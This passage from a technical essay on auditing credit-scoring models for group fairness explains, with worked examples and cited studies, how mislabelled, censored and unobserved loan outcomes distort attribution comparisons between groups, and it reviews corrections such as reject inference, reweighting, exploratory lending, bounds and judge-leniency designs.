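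The stratum of recorded defaulters would still consist mostly of people who had not defaulted on the mortgage, so their average attribution would be slightly positive in both groups. An auditor could therefore find almost no gap between the groups even though most of the people compared were mislabelled.

### Effects on CEC and GCIG

Wrong labels also change the averages that Popoola and Sheppard's methods use as baselines. In the first case in the table of errors, with debt ratios of 30 and 50, group 1's recorded defaulters have an average ratio of 44.3 instead of 50. GCIG explains each recorded defaulter once against a baseline of 50 and once against a baseline of 44.3. With a common weight of −0.05, the two attributions differ by 0.29 before normalising.

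Wrong labels do not harm CEC if the model uses the same rule for both groups and the matches are exact. In this example, however, no recorded defaulter in group 0 has a debt ratio of 30, so CEC must either leave out the group 1 repayers wrongly recorded as defaulters or match them with people whose ratio is 50.

### Loans that have not finished

A loan in good standing may still default later. Statisticians call such a loan "censored" because they know only that it had not defaulted when it was last checked. If a lender records every such loan as repaid, it will mislabel some future defaulters as repayers, but never the reverse.

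Suppose a lender makes 36-month loans and 20% of each group eventually default, at a steady pace over the three years. Group 0's loans have all finished, but group 1's are 18 months old because the lender began serving that group later. Of every 1,000 people in group 1, 100 have defaulted. The lender records the other 900 as repayers, although 100 of them (11%) will default. If the attribution is +0.5 for people who will repay and −0.5 for people who will default, the recorded repayers average +0.39 in group 1 and +0.5 in group 0.

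Recorded defaulters are still at −0.5 in both groups. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, prove a similar result for error rates. In lending terms, if the only mistake is recording defaulters as repayers, and missed defaulters are as likely to be approved as known ones, the approval rate among recorded defaulters equals the rate among all defaulters, however many are missed. The second condition may fail for recent loans, since people who default in the first few months may have been in worse financial shape from the start than those who default in the third year.

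#### A fixed observation window

One solution is to define the outcome as default within, say, 12 months and to use only loans the lender has observed for all 12. By that definition, no label is recorded too early, but the lender has to leave out its newest loans. *The loss optimisation of loan recovery decision times using forecast cash flows* (2020) warns that too short a window misses much of what happens to a portfolio because the loans have not matured.

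A window also does not help if the groups default at different times. Suppose 20% of each group eventually default, but a 12-month window includes three quarters of the defaults in group 0 and only half in group 1. Recorded repayers then average +0.44 in group 0 and +0.39 in group 1 under the same common rule. This gap is an artefact if the auditor wants to know whether people eventually repay. If the auditor is interested only in 12-month default, the labels are correct and the gap reflects a real difference in who the 12-month repayers are.

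#### Survival methods

Survival methods use unfinished loans without assuming how they will end. *Flexible Group Fairness Metrics for Survival Analysis* (2022) gives the usual setup, in which each loan has a time to default and a censoring time when observation stops. The data contain the earlier of these two times and a marker showing whether it is a default or a censoring time.

Let $h_t$ be the chance that a loan still in good standing at the start of month $t$ defaults during that month. A model finds the values of $h_t$ that make the data most probable. A loan that defaults in month 10 and one that the lender last saw in good standing at the end of month 10 contribute, respectively,

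$$h_{10}\prod_{s=1}^{9}(1-h_s)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\prod_{s=1}^{10}(1-h_s)$$

*Gradient Boosting Survival Tree with Applications in Credit Scoring* (2019) applies this approach to consumer loans, using decision trees to predict whether and when each borrower will default.

Suppose 10 of 100 loans default in their first year. Of the other 90, 40 were made only a year ago. The remaining 50 were made two years ago, and 5 of them defaulted in their second year. Recording the 85 loans that have not defaulted as repaid gives a default rate of 15%. A survival estimate multiplies the chances of getting through each year without defaulting, 90% and 90%, to get 81%, which means a two-year default rate of 19%.

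An auditor could sort people by outcome by counting each one-year-old loan as nine tenths of a repayer and one tenth of a defaulter. This gives the right number of defaulters, but it would distort the average attributions, because loans that go on to default tend to be riskier. To avoid this distortion, the auditor would need each borrower's own chance of default. The calculation also assumes that new loans will perform like similar older ones, which would be wrong if the lender had recently relaxed its standards.

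#### Early repayment

Early repayment also ends observation. If a borrower pays off a 36-month loan in month 10, the lender knows that the loan was repaid but not whether the borrower could have kept up payments for 36 months, which may be the outcome the label is meant to record. Treating the loan as censored assumes that the borrower would have done as well as similar borrowers who kept their loans. That may be too pessimistic, since people who refinance early often qualify for a cheaper loan. Statisticians call early repayment a "competing event" and can instead estimate the chance that a loan defaults before the borrower pays it off.

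Leaving out unfinished loans can still distort the comparison. Boddupalli kept only finished LendingClub loans, including some made as late as the end of 2018. Those late loans could be included only if they ended before the data were compiled. Suppose that after a year, 60 of 1,000 new loans have defaulted, 140 have been repaid early and 800 are still running. The default rate is 30% among finished loans but 6% among all 1,000. If one income group took out a larger share of its loans in the final years, the comparison could partly reflect the age of the loans.

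### When the terms of the loan cause the default

A label can be accurate and still depend on what the lender did. A high interest rate raises the monthly payment, which makes default more likely. If a lender charges one group more, some of that group's defaulters would have repaid on the other group's terms.

Defaults caused by more expensive loans affect the averages in the same way as recording errors. If such loans lead to default for 10% of the people in group 1 who would otherwise have repaid, the group's defaulters average −0.21 in the earlier example, even though every record is correct.

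In *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination*, Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate this effect. They assumed that sex can influence a person's finances, that both can influence the loan terms, and that all three can influence repayment. They then trained a model of these relationships and used it to predict what would have happened if men had received the terms the model would give them as women, and the reverse. The terms that changed were the loan's size and length on German Credit, and its size and regular payment on data from the lender Home Credit.

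| Dataset | Change in terms | Defaulters who would repay | Repayers who would default |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Men get women's terms | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| German Credit | Women get men's terms | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| Home Credit | Men get women's terms | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Home Credit | Women get men's terms | 0.24% | 0.30% |

Women's loans were smaller, and the results suggest that more cautious lending would have kept some men from defaulting. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the apparently generous terms harmed these men.

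The estimates are shaky. German Credit has only 300 defaulters, so 8% of the men among them is at most 24 people, and the dataset does not reliably identify sex. The model also assumes that no hidden factor affects both loan terms and repayment. Lenders charge some borrowers more because they are risky, so an analyst who cannot see everything the lender saw will blame the terms for some defaults that would have happened anyway. Many public datasets also leave out interest rates.

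Majumdar and colleagues propose scoring applicants by averaging each one's predicted risk over the same range of loan terms. An auditor who wanted to sort borrowers by repayment outcome would need to know whether each person would have repaid on those same terms, which is harder to find out.

### How much error would change the conclusion?

An auditor who does not know the error rate can ask how many wrong labels would overturn a finding. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) did this for COMPAS, whose labels record rearrest rather than reoffending, in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. They assumed that some white defendants reoffended without being rearrested and, to keep the calculation simple, that the labels of Black defendants were correct. They did not assume which white defendants had reoffended undetected, and calculated the most extreme results possible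 for each number of hidden reoffenders.

COMPAS had appeared well calibrated for both Black and white defendants. Only 20 hidden reoffenders would make a statistical test reject this if all of them were at score level 8, or 30 if they were spread out so that no more than about 10% of reoffenders at any level were hidden. In a second test, hidden reoffenders amounting to 4% of white defendants could overturn the finding, and 7% might overturn it regardless of who they were.

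Fogliato and colleagues also examined the well-known gaps in COMPAS's error rates. Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS wrongly flagged a smaller share of white defendants than Black defendants, and among those who were rearrested, it missed a larger share of white defendants. Equal reoffending rates would not necessarily remove these gaps, which some people attribute to different rearrest rates. If 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being rearrested, the two groups would have the same true reoffending rate, but for most ways of choosing those defendants, the gaps would be larger than those observed.

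This follows from the mixture formula. White defendants had a recorded false positive rate of 23% and a recorded false negative rate of 48%. Accounting for hidden reoffenders brings the false positive rate closer to that of Black defendants only if COMPAS flagged fewer than 23% of those hidden reoffenders, and brings the false negative rate closer only if it flagged more than 52% of them. These conditions cannot both hold, so at least one gap must stay the same or grow.

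Accounting for label errors can also remove evidence of bias. In sentencing data from Pennsylvania, a risk score the researchers built overestimated rearrest among white offenders. The score would appear calibrated if 1,001 of them, or 6.9% of all white reoffenders, had reoffended without being rearrested.

The same method works for attributions. In the first example, group 1 had 280 recorded defaulters, 80 with an attribution of +0.5 and 200 with −0.5. Suppose an auditor believes that up to 80 of them really repaid but does not know which. If all 80 people at +0.5 repaid, the true defaulters average −0.5. If 80 of the people at −0.5 repaid instead, the average is −0.1. Group 0's average of −0.5 is within this range, so wrong labels could account for the whole gap. If the auditor could show that at most 40 labels were wrong, group 1's average could be no lower than −0.33, and a gap of at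 least 0.17 would remain.

Fawkes and colleagues automate this kind of analysis. The user draws a diagram of how the error arises and sets a limit on its size. A program then searches for the largest and smallest values of a fairness measure that fit the data. Across 14 datasets, with 18 models trained on each, they found that even small errors could make many measures uninformative. In one test, they trained a model on the Adult data to satisfy equalized odds. If 5% of labels were wrong and another 5% of the population were missing from the data, the true equalized odds gap could be as large as mathematically possible.

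These are worst cases, and real errors are unlikely to fall on exactly the people whose wrong labels would distort the results most. Demographic parity was the most robust measure, as expected, because it doesn't use outcomes. A raw attribution gap over everyone has the same advantage, although it also reflects differences in base rates.

Fawkes and colleagues identify selection and the lender's influence on default as problems with German Credit and the credit-card default data, but they do not include label error. That seems generous to the datasets, given how much the definition of default varies.

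### Training on wrong labels

Labels that are wrong more often for one group can also cause harm when a lender uses them to train a fairer model. Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, flipped 30% of women's labels at random in the Adult data and left men's labels unchanged. They then required the model to have equal true positive rates for women and men on the altered labels. This requirement lowered test accuracy from 91.6% to 88.3% for women and from 80.4% to 73.0% for men.

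Wang and colleagues also derive a formula for a model that satisfies equalized odds on the recorded labels. Write $\widetilde{T}$ and $\widetilde{F}$ for its recorded true and false positive rates, and $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ for the share of true positives in each group that the records show as negatives. The gap in true positive rates on correct labels is then

$$|T_0-T_1|=|\widetilde{T}-\widetilde{F}|\times|\epsilon_0-\epsilon_1|$$

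If the recorded rates are 90% and 30% and the error rates differ by 10 percentage points, the true gap is 6 points. By this formula, equal error rates don't distort the gap.

That conclusion depends on a strong assumption, that among people with the same recorded label, the model's prediction is unrelated to the true outcome. A model that uses income will often break this assumption, because among recorded defaulters it may approve those who had high incomes and really repaid. Suppose the default rate is 10% in group 0 and 30% in group 1, and a lender approves every repayer and no defaulter, which satisfies equalized odds. If 10% of repayers in each group are wrongly recorded as defaulters, the lender appears to approve 47% of defaulters in group 0 and 19% in group 1. Forcing these rates to match would make this lender, which already treats the groups equally, treat them differently.

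They tested two corrections on data with deliberately altered labels. "Surrogate loss" changes the penalty for each training mistake so that the label errors cancel out on average, and "group peer loss" subtracts a penalty calculated from randomly paired inputs and labels. On Adult, the largest gap in error rates was 0.5% with correct labels and 8.4% with altered ones. Surrogate loss reduced it to 1.5%, and group peer loss to 1.2%. On German Credit, surrogate loss increased the gap from 2.7% to 11.8%. Group peer loss reduced it to zero, but its accuracy was 70.0%, the same as a model that approves everyone.

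More recent work also finds that ordinary fairness methods work poorly when labels are biased. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a bank whose repayment labels are inaccurate for one gender. Most methods that adjust decisions after training failed to meet any of the group fairness criteria. The exceptions were leaving gender out of the model and requiring equal approval rates. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), which uses data from outside lending, finds that biased labels made models considerably more unfair than underrepresenting one group did.

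### What each correction needs to know

If an auditor knows the shares of wrong labels, the mixture formulas can be reversed to recover the true averages:

$$m_{D,g}=\frac{(1-c_{R,g})\,\tilde m_{D,g}-c_{D,g}\,\tilde m_{R,g}}{1-c_{D,g}-c_{R,g}}$$

In the first example, $c_R=0$ and $c_D=80/280$, and the formula correctly gives −0.5 for group 1. If the auditor had guessed that 20% of the recorded defaulters were repayers, the formula would give −0.39 and leave a false gap of 0.11. The other methods also need information that the labels do not provide.

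| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Reversing the mixture | The share of wrong labels in each group's strata, and wrongly labelled people who are typical of their true outcome |
| Fixed window | Payment records for the whole window, and similar timing of defaults in both groups if the aim is to measure eventual repayment |
| Survival model | The date of each loan's last observation, and unfinished loans that will perform like similar older ones |
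| Worst-case limits | A maximum number of wrong labels |
| Surrogate loss | Both error rates for each group |
| Group peer loss | The sum of the two error rates for each group, and the group's true default rate if it is not 50% |
| Common loan terms | The effect of the terms on each borrower's chance of default |

Boddupalli shows the risk of estimating the error rates from the model itself, by assuming that a label is wrong when it contradicts a confident prediction. A common cleaning rule treats a default as an error if the model's predicted probability of default was below 15%. This rule removes a larger share of defaulters from whichever group has lower predicted risk. On the LendingClub data, it would discard 2.40% of defaults by high-income borrowers and 0.38% of those by low-income borrowers, though nothing suggests that these labels were wrong.

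An auditor can repeat the comparison with several thresholds for default, such as 60, 90 and 120 days overdue, to see how much the results depend on the definition. *Comment*, a response to an article by the statistician David Hand, says that credit scorers already tend to avoid models whose results depend heavily on arbitrary choices.

Checking a random sample of files against payment histories gives the best evidence of clerical errors. If 57 of 200 recorded defaulters in group 1 turn out to have repaid, the share of wrong labels is about 28%, give or take 6 percentage points. The auditor can then average the attributions of the 143 confirmed defaulters, without assuming that the other 57 were typical repayers. The auditor should also check recorded repayers, since some may have defaulted, but finding enough of these errors could take a very large sample if defaults are rare.

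## Rejected applicants whose repayment is never seen

A lender learns whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. Some of the applicants it rejects would have repaid and others would have defaulted, but it cannot tell which from its records. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Unlike a wrong label, which puts a person in the wrong outcome stratum, a missing label leaves the person out of both strata. An auditor who compares repayers is therefore comparing only those whom an earlier lender approved. Waiting can supply the missing label for an unfinished loan, but not for a loan that was never made.

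The comparison can leave out most applicants. *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 53,367 loans that LendingClub issued in 2012 and 337,277 applications it rejected that year.

### How past approvals create and hide gaps

Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants have the same finances and repayment prospects. A new model scores both groups with the same rule, which gives the debt ratio a weight of −0.05, and the auditor uses a baseline of 40. An earlier lender approved everyone in group 0, but in group 1 it approved only people with a debt ratio of 20.

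| True outcome | Debt ratio | Attribution | People in each group | Approved, group 0 | Approved, group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 20 | +1.0 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Would repay | 40 | 0 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Would default | 60 | −1.0 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

Would-be repayers have an average attribution of +0.5 in both groups, but the recorded repayers average +0.5 in group 0 and +1.0 in group 1. The gap comes entirely from the earlier lender's decisions. That lender was stricter with group 1 and approved only its safest applicants, which makes the new model seem to favour group 1 even though that group was worse off.

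GCIG has the same problem because its baselines are each group's average recorded repayer, whose debt ratio is 30 in group 0 and 20 in group 1. CEC would pair people with a ratio of 20 across the groups and find no gap, but it would have no match for the 400 repayers in group 0 with a ratio of 40.

Selection can also hide a gap. Suppose the new model gives debt a weight of −0.05 for group 0 but only −0.025 for group 1. Low-debt repayers in group 1 then get +0.5 instead of +1.0. The average over all would-be repayers is +0.5 in group 0 and +0.25 in group 1. Among recorded repayers, the average is +0.5 in both groups, so the model seems to treat them alike even though its debt weight depends on group.

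An earlier lender can hide a difference between the groups even if it used one standard for everyone. If three quarters of group 1's would-be repayers had a ratio of 40, a common rule would give that group's would-be repayers an average of +0.25, compared with +0.5 in group 0. But if the lender had approved only people with a ratio of 20, the recorded repayers in both groups would all have +1.0.

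The size of the distortion follows from a short formula. Among people in one group with the same true outcome, let $a$ be a person's attribution, $\pi$ the probability that the earlier lender approved that person, and $\bar\pi$ the average of $\pi$. If $m$ is the average attribution of all these people, the average among those with a recorded outcome is

$$\tilde m = m+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,\pi)}{\bar\pi}$$

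For group 1's repayers, the covariance is 0.25 and the approval rate is 0.5, so selection adds 0.5. Selection would add nothing if approvals were unrelated to attributions within the stratum. That is unlikely in lending, because the old and new scoring rules usually share many inputs.

### When approval is the label

When approval is the label, as in the HMDA data, every applicant has a label, but the strata divide applicants by approval rather than repayment. In the example, approved applicants average +0.2 in group 0, where defaulters now count as creditworthy, and +1.0 in group 1, so the gap is 0.8 instead of 0.5. The 400 people in group 1 who would have repaid but were too indebted for the earlier lender now count as bad risks.

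Using the earlier lender's approvals as the label also makes that lender fair by definition. A model that copied its decisions would approve everyone with a positive label and reject everyone with a negative one, so it would satisfy equalized odds. Yet the same model would approve all the applicants in group 0 who would repay but only half of those in group 1.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, point out a similar problem for a lender that does have repayment records. If it measures approval rates only among repayers it approved, the rate will be 100% in every group, however many rejected applicants would have repaid.

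### Reject inference

Credit scorers have long tried to fill in the missing labels, a practice called reject inference. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) review the main methods in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*.

The crudest method labels every rejected applicant as a defaulter. In the example, this would leave the gap among repayers at 0.5 and create another among defaulters, who would average −1.0 in group 0 and −0.33 in group 1. Lenders can instead check whether a rejected applicant repaid another loan, but Blattner and Nelson's mortgage data show that default on one loan is a poor predictor of default on another.

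Other methods train a model on approved applicants and use it to predict how the rejected ones would have behaved. A lender can label everyone above a certain predicted risk as a defaulter. If that cut-off is 50%, a rejected applicant with a 30% risk counts as a repayer, although three in ten such people would default. "Parcelling" avoids this by sorting rejected applicants into bands of predicted risk and randomly labelling the expected share of each band as defaulters. In self-learning, the lender labels only the applicants whose predicted outcomes are most certain, retrains the model with those labels, and repeats. Early labelling mistakes can then lead to more, because the model is retrained on them.

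All these methods depend on a model trained only on approved applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that there is little empirical evidence that the established techniques improve credit scores. Their data included a rare sample with known outcomes for accepted and rejected applicants. They trained models with different settings and ranked them by AUC, first on accepted applicants and then on the full sample. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.0132, so performance on accepted applicants was almost no help in predicting which model would perform best on all applicants.

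Equal prediction errors in each group do not cancel out if the groups have different rejection rates. Valdrighi and colleagues show this for the difference between two groups' repayment rates. If $r_g$ is the share of group $g$ that the lender rejected, and $\epsilon_g$ is how far the model overestimates repayment among those people, the estimated difference is wrong by

$$r_1\epsilon_1-r_0\epsilon_0$$

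If the model overestimates rejected applicants' repayment rate by 10 percentage points in both groups, and the lender rejected 50% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, then the estimated repayment rate is 5 points too high for group 1 as a whole and 2 points too high for group 0. This makes group 1 look 3 points better relative to group 0 than it is.

### Learning from similar applicants

An auditor does not have to give each rejected applicant a single label. Let $\mu(x)$ be the probability that someone with file $x$ defaults, estimated from approved applicants. Counting each applicant as $1-\mu(x)$ of a repayer gives an estimate for all would-be repayers in group $g$:

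$$m_{R,g}=\frac{E[a(X)\,(1-\mu(X))\mid g]}{E[1-\mu(X)\mid g]}$$

In the example, people in group 0's records with a ratio of 40 repay and those with a ratio of 60 default. Applying these rates to group 1's rejected applicants gives the correct average of +0.5.

Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, use this kind of extrapolation to compare credit models. They had 7,414 applications for personal loans at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, of which 44.9% led to a loan. The rest include people who turned down the bank's offer. Nobody knew whether the applicants without loans would have defaulted, so the researchers estimated each applicant's probability of getting a loan and of defaulting, then used these probabilities to simulate both events for everyone.

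They compared the average predicted risk of applicants from disadvantaged regions with that of other applicants. Models that used extrapolation had smaller gaps than those that used reweighting, and similar accuracy. Testing on funded applicants alone understated the gaps for every method. However, these were raw gaps, not gaps among people with the same repayment outcome. The simulated loan decisions also depended only on recorded information, so the main assumption behind extrapolation was true by design.

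The assumption is that, among people with identical files, the lender's decision is unrelated to whether they would repay. It fails if loan officers learn something that isn't in the file. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants with the same file would repay. After interviewing them, an officer approves 40, of whom 36 repay. A model trained on these loans predicts that 90% of the 60 rejected applicants, or 54 people, would repay, when only 24 would.

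Extrapolation also requires the lender to have approved at least some people with every kind of file. But *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reports that LendingClub's lowest funded credit score in 2014 was 662, and that 66% of the applications it declined were below that. Any estimate of how those applicants would have repaid depends on the functional form the model assumes, because nobody with a score that low got a loan.

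The records of rejected applicants and borrowers may also not be comparable. *Hidden Tails* notes that LendingClub's records of rejected applicants give the amount they requested, whereas the credit department may have reduced the amount shown on an issued loan. Attributions for loan size would then mean different things for rejected applicants and borrowers.

#### Reweighting

With reweighting, the auditor uses only approved applicants but counts each one more heavily if similar people were unlikely to get a loan. Someone with a 25% chance of approval counts four times, once for themselves and three times for similar people whom the lender rejected. Reweighting requires the same two assumptions as extrapolation, and its estimates become unstable when approval is very unlikely.

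Bücker illustrates this with a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 consumer-credit applications. It accepted 63.4% of applications from existing customers but only 6.5% of those from new ones. The most heavily weighted borrower represented 307 applicants, and the weighted data were about as informative as data on 342 equally weighted people. Leaving out new customers made the weights more stable but removed the people whose missing outcomes matter most.

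#### A variable the lender ignored

If officers do use information outside the file, statisticians can sometimes correct for it with a "shadow variable", a characteristic that predicts repayment but has no effect on approval once repayment and the other characteristics are held fixed. Bücker and co-authors used the number of months at the current address in an earlier study of the German bank. In the reanalysis, this barely predicted repayment, with a test statistic of 0.33 against a usual minimum of 10. Only the credit bureau score passed that test, but the bank used that score to make decisions.

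The correction therefore revealed little about how the bank had chosen applicants. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, the odds of approval could have been anywhere from 1.6 to about 630,000 times higher for good risks than for bad ones. That range is approximate because Bücker could not establish how reliable the interval was. LendingClub's 2014 data had no suitable variable either, which is to be expected because lenders use whatever information helps them predict repayment.

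### Lending to people who would be refused

A lender can find out directly by approving some people it would normally reject. Suppose it lends to a random 5% of the 600 rejected applicants in group 1. Of these 30 people, about 20 will repay, and each represents 20 rejected applicants. The auditor therefore counts about 400 repayers with an attribution of 0 alongside the 400 with +1.0, and the average is +0.5. If 15 or 25 people happened to repay instead, the average would be +0.57 or +0.44, still much closer to the truth than +1.0.

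If each of the ten defaults costs about 4.6 times what a good loan earns, as in the example from Hardt and colleagues, the experiment loses about as much as 26 good loans earn, or 6% of the profit from group 1's existing 400 loans. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *The Illusion of Improvement*, found that approving 2–5% of rejected applicants was enough to diagnose how badly selection had affected a lender's models, at almost no cost in their experiments. They also found that making these loans improved the quality of rejections but lowered ordinary accuracy. A lender that judged the experiment by accuracy alone would probably stop it.

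Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, set the number of exploratory loans by capping the share of approved borrowers who default. If at most a share $\alpha_0$ of $n$ ordinary borrowers default and the cap is $\alpha$, the lender can make

$$\frac{n(\alpha-\alpha_0)}{1-\alpha}$$

exploratory loans, even if every one of them goes bad. With 1,000 ordinary loans, a default rate of 10% and a cap of 15%, it can make 58. The lender must know the ordinary default rate fairly well, and every kind of applicant must have some chance of getting an exploratory loan.

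They simulated 40 rounds of decisions with census data on about 251,000 Californians, treating an income above \$50,000 as repayment. Among people who would repay, the gap in approval rates between White and Black people was 0.06 with the most complete version of their method and 0.11 with a fairness constraint but no exploration, a difference smaller than the margins of error. On the German Credit dataset, exploration did not reduce the corresponding gap between men and women.

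Keswani and colleagues also consider choosing rejected applicants who look likely to repay, which can cut losses, or choosing more applicants from groups with little data, which can speed up learning. The people who get loans are then no longer a random sample of those rejected, so an auditor needs to know each applicant's chance of selection to weight the results correctly.

Lending decisions can also change later applications, since a repaid loan improves a person's credit record. Valdrighi and colleagues simulate this with a credit score that rises after repayment, falls after default and stays the same after a rejection. Their method predicts the missing outcomes and discourages the lender from rejecting people too different from those it has approved. The gap in approval rates among people who would repay fell to 0.03, compared with 0.30 to 0.41 for methods that measured fairness only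 among approved applicants. The simulated lender earned about 23% less.

These results are promising, but in the simulation the lender's decisions depended only on information available to the prediction model. The main version of the method also gave every applicant some chance of a loan. When Valdrighi and colleagues tested a version that automatically rejected applicants below a certain chance of approval, the gap was still only 0.05.

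### Bounds instead of guesses

An auditor who does not trust any of these assumptions can calculate the highest and lowest averages that fit the data. In the original example, group 0 has no missing outcomes, so its repayers average +0.5. Group 1 has 400 recorded repayers at +1.0 and 600 rejected applicants, 400 with an attribution of 0 and 200 with −1.0. The average for group 1's repayers is highest, at +1.0, if none of the rejected applicants would have repaid, and lowest, at +0.2, if all of them would have. This range includes +0.5, so the data are consistent with no gap between the groups.

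Outside knowledge can narrow the range. If the auditor has good reason to believe that at least 300 of the 600 would have repaid, the average is at most 400/700, or +0.57.

Bücker describes another limit, which allows for private information but restricts how much it helped the lender. Suppose 10% of approved borrowers with a certain file default. If the lender was between one and two times as likely to approve good risks as bad ones with that file, the default rate among all applicants with the file is between 10% and 18%. The auditor can raise the limit from two to three or four and see when the conclusion changes. The auditor cannot tell from the data which limit is right, but the assumption is explicit.

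### What lenient judges reveal

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull faced the same problem in their work on bail in New York City, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. The researchers define misconduct as missing a hearing or being rearrested. The court can observe this only for defendants who are released, so no one knows whether those who were detained would have done the same.

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) solves this by using differences between judges. The city assigns judges to shifts by a rotating calendar, so defendants arrested at the same time and place get a judge more or less at random. Strict and lenient judges should therefore see similar defendants.

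If a judge released every defendant, the misconduct rate among the people she released would be the rate for all her defendants. No real judge is that lenient, but many release a large share of defendants, and some release 85% or more. The researchers plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extend the trend to a release rate of 100%. If judges who release 70% of defendants have a misconduct rate of 30%, and judges who release 85% have a rate of 33%, a straight line through those two points gives an estimate of 36% at full release.

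The first study examined the judges' own decisions. They released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. By the most conservative estimate, 4.2 points of that gap remained between defendants with the same misconduct potential, which is whether a person would commit misconduct if released.

#### The 8-point gap in recommendations

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold and colleagues then applied the method to an algorithm, using data on 595,186 cases and 268 judges. They trained the algorithm on released defendants, without race as an input, and set it to recommend release for 73% of people, the same rate as the judges.

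To compare people with the same misconduct potential, they needed two numbers for each race. One is $\mu$, the share of defendants who would commit misconduct if released. The other is $\rho$, the share who would commit misconduct and whom the algorithm would release anyway. Each comes from its own extrapolation across judges. If $T$ is the overall share that the algorithm would release, the release rates by outcome are

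$$\text{would commit misconduct: }\frac{\rho}{\mu}\qquad\qquad\text{would not: }\frac{T-\rho}{1-\mu}$$

No individual detained defendant needs a label.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct ($\mu$) | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Would commit misconduct and algorithm recommends release ($\rho$) | 22.6% | 21.3% |
| Release rate among people who would commit misconduct ($\rho/\mu$) | 65% | 49% |

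Among people who would not commit misconduct, the estimated release rates are about 85% and 83%. Weighting the two gaps by how common each outcome is gives an overall gap of 7.9 points, about three quarters of the 10.4-point raw gap. Other ways of extending the trend give 8.0 and 8.6 points.

The gap does not show that the algorithm uses a different rule for each race. The estimated misconduct rates differ by 9 points, and when base rates differ, even an accurate rule applied to every race usually leaves a gap among people with the same outcome. Rearrests also depend on policing, and extrapolation does not correct labels that are wrong because of policing.

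Selection made surprisingly little difference. A simple comparison among released defendants gave a gap only 1.2 points smaller, perhaps because the judges released nearly three quarters of defendants, so a minority of outcomes were missing.

#### Risk scores and accuracy

In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold and colleagues study risk scores instead of yes-or-no recommendations. They first fitted a conventional score to released defendants, using 12 characteristics other than race. This score was 2.5 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same misconduct potential. They then fitted a new score that corrected for missing outcomes and subtracted the racial differences in inputs, as described earlier. The new score removed the gap and lowered the mean squared error (the average squared difference between predicted risk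 and outcome) by 12.1%.

The two benefits, which the researchers call a rare "free lunch", have separate causes. Without the fairness adjustment, correcting for missing outcomes reduced the error by about 12.5% and hardly changed the racial gap. The fairness adjustment, which removes the differences in inputs, then closed the gap but lost a little of the accuracy gain. When the researchers skipped the correction for missing outcomes and adjusted the inputs using only released defendants, the remaining gap was still small and statistically insignificant.

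The conventional score was also a weak baseline. Its mean squared error was 0.24, about the same as giving every defendant a 39% risk, roughly the earlier study's estimate of the overall misconduct rate.

The method would work for attributions too. Let $Y$ be 1 for default and 0 for repayment. For each loan officer, an auditor would average $a\times Y$ and $Y$ among approved applicants in group $g$, and extend both trends to an approval rate of 100%. The average attributions are then

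$$m_{D,g}=\frac{E[aY\mid g]}{E[Y\mid g]},\qquad m_{R,g}=\frac{E[a\mid g]-E[aY\mid g]}{1-E[Y\mid g]}$$

The remaining term, $E[a\mid g]$, is the average attribution over all applicants, which the auditor can calculate without knowing who would repay.

### Is there a comparable lender?

Arnold and colleagues suggest lending as a possible use. In the closest study of credit, *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (2021), Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues used the quasi-random assignment of loan examiners at a high-cost lender in the UK. They found that examiners were biased against immigrant and older applicants when judged by long-run profits, but not when judged by the short-run measure the firm used to evaluate examiners. A decision rule based on predicted long-run profit could have removed the bias and earned the lender more.

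This design shows that some lenders have the necessary kind of variation. But Dobbie and colleagues estimate the profitability of marginal applicants, whom a lenient examiner would approve and a strict one would reject. An audit that compares all would-be repayers also has to include people whom every examiner would reject.

Blattner and Nelson also study marginal borrowers, using changes in the number of mortgages that banks made around regulatory examinations. If an examination leads a bank to make ten more loans and three more borrowers default, the marginal default rate is 30%. Again, this method gives no direct information about applicants far below the cut-off.

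Reaching those applicants would usually take a much longer extrapolation than in New York.

| Data | Cases or applications | Released or funded |
|---|---|---|
| New York bail, 2008–2013 | 595,186 | 73.0% |
| Commonwealth Bank of Australia | 7,414 | 44.9% |
| German bank | 9,780 | 40.9% |
| LendingClub, 2012 | 390,644 | 13.7% |
| LendingClub, 2014 | 1,839,397 | 12.1% |

Suppose officers who approve 30%, 40% and 50% of applicants have default rates of 4%, 4.8% and 6%. A straight line fitted to these points predicts a default rate of about 11% if the lender approved everyone. A slightly curved line, which fits the three points exactly, predicts 18%. The observed loans give little reason to prefer one prediction to the other.

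Mortgages look more promising, since lenders approved most White and African-American applicants in the 2019 home-purchase data described earlier. But those data cover many lenders, and an auditor would need applicants within a single lender to be assigned at random to decision-makers with different approval rates. If the lender applies a fixed scorecard cut-off to every application, the officer handling the file does not affect the decision.

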